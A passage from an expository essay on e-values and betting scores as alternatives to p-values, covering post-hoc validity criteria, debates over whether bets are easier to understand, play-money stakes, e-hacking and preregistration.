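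This guarantee is weaker than it may sound, because it ensures only that strong claims are rare overall when the null hypothesis is true. Suppose that under the null hypothesis an e-value is 100 with probability 0.5%, 10 with probability 5%, and 0 otherwise. A researcher who rejects at the 1% level when it is 100 and at the 10% level when it is 10 satisfies the guarantee exactly, since 0.005 × 100 + 0.05 × 10 = 1. If the null hypothesis is true, she rejects at the 1% level only 0.5% of the time, but all of those rejections are wrong.

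Ramdas and Wang allow that this guarantee may not be the only way to define validity for levels chosen afterwards. Koning (2026), in *Axioms for validity*, calls the earlier arguments for it heuristic and notes that several papers instead require the probability of a false rejection to be at most the average level used. That requirement seems too lenient. Suppose the null hypothesis is true, and a researcher uses the 10% level and does not reject in 91% of her studies, but rejects at the 0.1% level in the other 9%. Her average level is about 9.1%, so she meets the requirement, although she makes a false claim at the 0.1% level in 9% of her studies. Under Grünwald's definition, her expected count is 90 (0.09/0.001), and the limit is 1.

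Koning derives Grünwald's criterion from three axioms. First, validity depends only on how often each decision occurs. Second, it agrees with the ordinary definition when the level is fixed. Third, when the level is chosen independently of the data, the resulting test is valid if the test is valid at every level that might be chosen, and invalid if it is invalid at every such level.

A similar condition on choosing between procedures separates e-values from p-values. Suppose that under the null hypothesis one p-value is spread evenly over the ranges 0 to 0.01 and 0.51 to 1, while another is spread evenly between 0.01 and 0.51. Both are invalid, because the first is 0.01 or less 2% of the time and the second is 0.05 or less 8% of the time. But if a fair coin decides which one to report, the result is spread evenly from 0 to 1 and so is a valid p-value. A coin toss between two invalid e-values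 always gives an invalid e-value, because both have expected values above 1. Koning's case for e-values depends on finding this behaviour of p-values unacceptable. Someone who cares only about the error rate of the whole procedure, including the coin toss, may not object to it.

Grünwald's criterion leaves few alternatives to e-values. Koning (2023), in *Post-hoc α Hypothesis Testing and the Post-hoc p-value*, proves that a p-value is valid for levels chosen after seeing the data if and only if its reciprocal is an e-value. Chugg, Lardy and colleagues (2025), in *On admissibility in post-hoc hypothesis testing*, study different sets of rules for choosing the level from the data and find that admissible tests must be based on e-values. When the level is constant, their theory yields the Neyman–Pearson lemma.

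*Family-wise Error Rate Control with E-values* (2025) extends the guarantee to the risk of making at least one false rejection among many hypotheses, and *Post-Hoc Large-Sample Statistical Inference* (2026) extends it to approximate methods for large samples.

### Is a bet easier to understand?

Shafer wants to replace p-values with betting scores largely because he thinks bets are simpler. He cites studies in which statistics teachers and scientists misinterpreted p-values. In his reply, he imagines telling a teenager either that he bet against a weather app and turned 1 dollar into 10, or that the app made errors of a size he would expect only 1% of the time under a statistical model. He asks which report the teenager could repeat to a classmate.

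Dawid hoped the idea would catch on but feared that statisticians and scientists would find betting less natural than poker players do. He also worried about the moral connotations of betting. Hennig said the paper failed to achieve its main aim. He pointed out that people often bet irrationally, that attitudes to betting differ between men and women, and that some people have gambling problems. He also objected that scientists shouldn't favour the outcomes that make them win. Osimani feared that doctors would exchange a method they use without understanding for one they understand even less. Ryan Martin, a statistician, argued that since p-values are here to stay, a second language might only complicate matters.

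Shafer replied that he viewed gambling rather negatively and had always voted against relaxing the laws that restrict it, but that keeping people from understanding a vice doesn't always curtail it. He does want scientists to try hard to win their play-money bets, including those against their own theories. This answers Hennig's objection only if journals also publish the losing bets.

Participants in the meeting called for experiments on whether people understand the alternatives to p-values better. Ter Schure said she would see whether she could design one, and Shafer discussed who should take part, from trained statisticians to teenagers. None of them reported results. Evidence that people misunderstand p-values does not show that they understand e-values. A useful experiment would check whether people who hear that someone turned 1 euro into 20 by betting against a forecast wrongly conclude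 that the forecast has only a 1 in 20 chance of being right.

### Imaginary stakes

Shafer says play money is enough because the bettor only wants to make a point. His colleague Harry Crane disagrees. He thinks much of science is what gamblers call a freeroll, a bet that can be won but not lost, because scientists gain from publishing in prominent journals while society suffers if the findings are wrong. He would disregard statistical claims unless the people making them faced real consequences for being wrong. Martin also thinks Shafer's proposal would be more convincing if scientists really bet.

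If two people declare the same bet in advance, one with real money and the other with play money, they get the same e-value and equally strong evidence. But real stakes could affect which bets people make and how many. A scientist with play money can always start again with another imaginary euro, and she may be tempted to ignore the ones she lost. Making her pay for each attempt would discourage this, although a single euro would hardly deter anyone whose career depends on a result. A complete public record of her bets would address the same problem without real money.

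### Reporting the best of many bets

E-hacking means making many bets and reporting only the best, or choosing a bet after seeing the data. In his 2025 slides, Grünwald says e-hacking is harder than p-hacking but still possible.

Suppose a scientist runs 20 independent studies of effects that don't exist. The chance that at least one gives a p-value of 0.05 or less is 64%. If she bets by likelihood ratio on a shift of two standard errors in each study, the chance that at least one e-value reaches 20 is about 12%. E-hacking is harder than p-hacking here because a likelihood-ratio bet reaches 20 less often than an ordinary 5% test rejects. It would be no harder with all-or-nothing bets, which succeed exactly as often as the ordinary tests reject.

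Under Shafer's rule, someone who makes several bets against the same forecaster or theory, each with its own money, must report her total final capital divided by her total initial capital. Suppose she stakes 1 euro on each of 20 all-or-nothing bets and only the last one wins, paying 20 euros. She ends with as much as she staked, so her betting score is 1 and she has no evidence against the forecaster or theory.

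This can understate the evidence if the losing attempts were promising. If she staked one euro on each of 20 bets and each returned 1.20 euros, her total score would be only 1.2. If she had instead started with a single euro and reinvested it throughout, her score would be about 38. Both methods are valid, but she has to choose between them before seeing the results.

Some methods leave even more room for choice. Universal inference can use a random split of the data, and a lucky split may give a much larger e-value than a typical one. Vovk notes that random splitting can lead different people to very different answers from the same data, and that e-values offer a remedy. A statistician can average the e-values from many splits, so that no single lucky split determines the result.

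Preregistration means recording the plan publicly before the data arrive. For a betting study, the plan should state the null hypothesis, the bet or the rule for updating it, which data to include, and how to combine several bets, but it doesn't need to fix the sample size. Readers can then check that the scientist didn't choose the alternative after seeing the data, drop patients with unfavorable results, or report an earlier peak as her final capital.

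Registering a bet does not stop the bettor from inventing data or placing other, unregistered bets. If the data already exist, registration doesn't prove that she hadn't looked at them. It also doesn't guarantee that the bet is sensible. Stephen Senn, a medical statistician, warned that a perfectly respectable bet on a clinical trial may be irrelevant given what is known about the patients. If the treated group happens to be much younger, a bet that ignores age may win even though the drug does nothing. Shafer agreed that both the forecast and the bet require deciding which such facts to use.

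Even when individual scientists preregister their bets, selective publication can make the evidence in the literature look stronger than it is. Suppose 20 laboratories each register an honest 5% bet of one euro against the same true hypothesis, and one of them wins. If journals publish only that study, readers see an e-value of 20, although the laboratories together staked 20 euros and ended with 20. To discover this, someone has to find the other 19 studies in the registry and learn their results.
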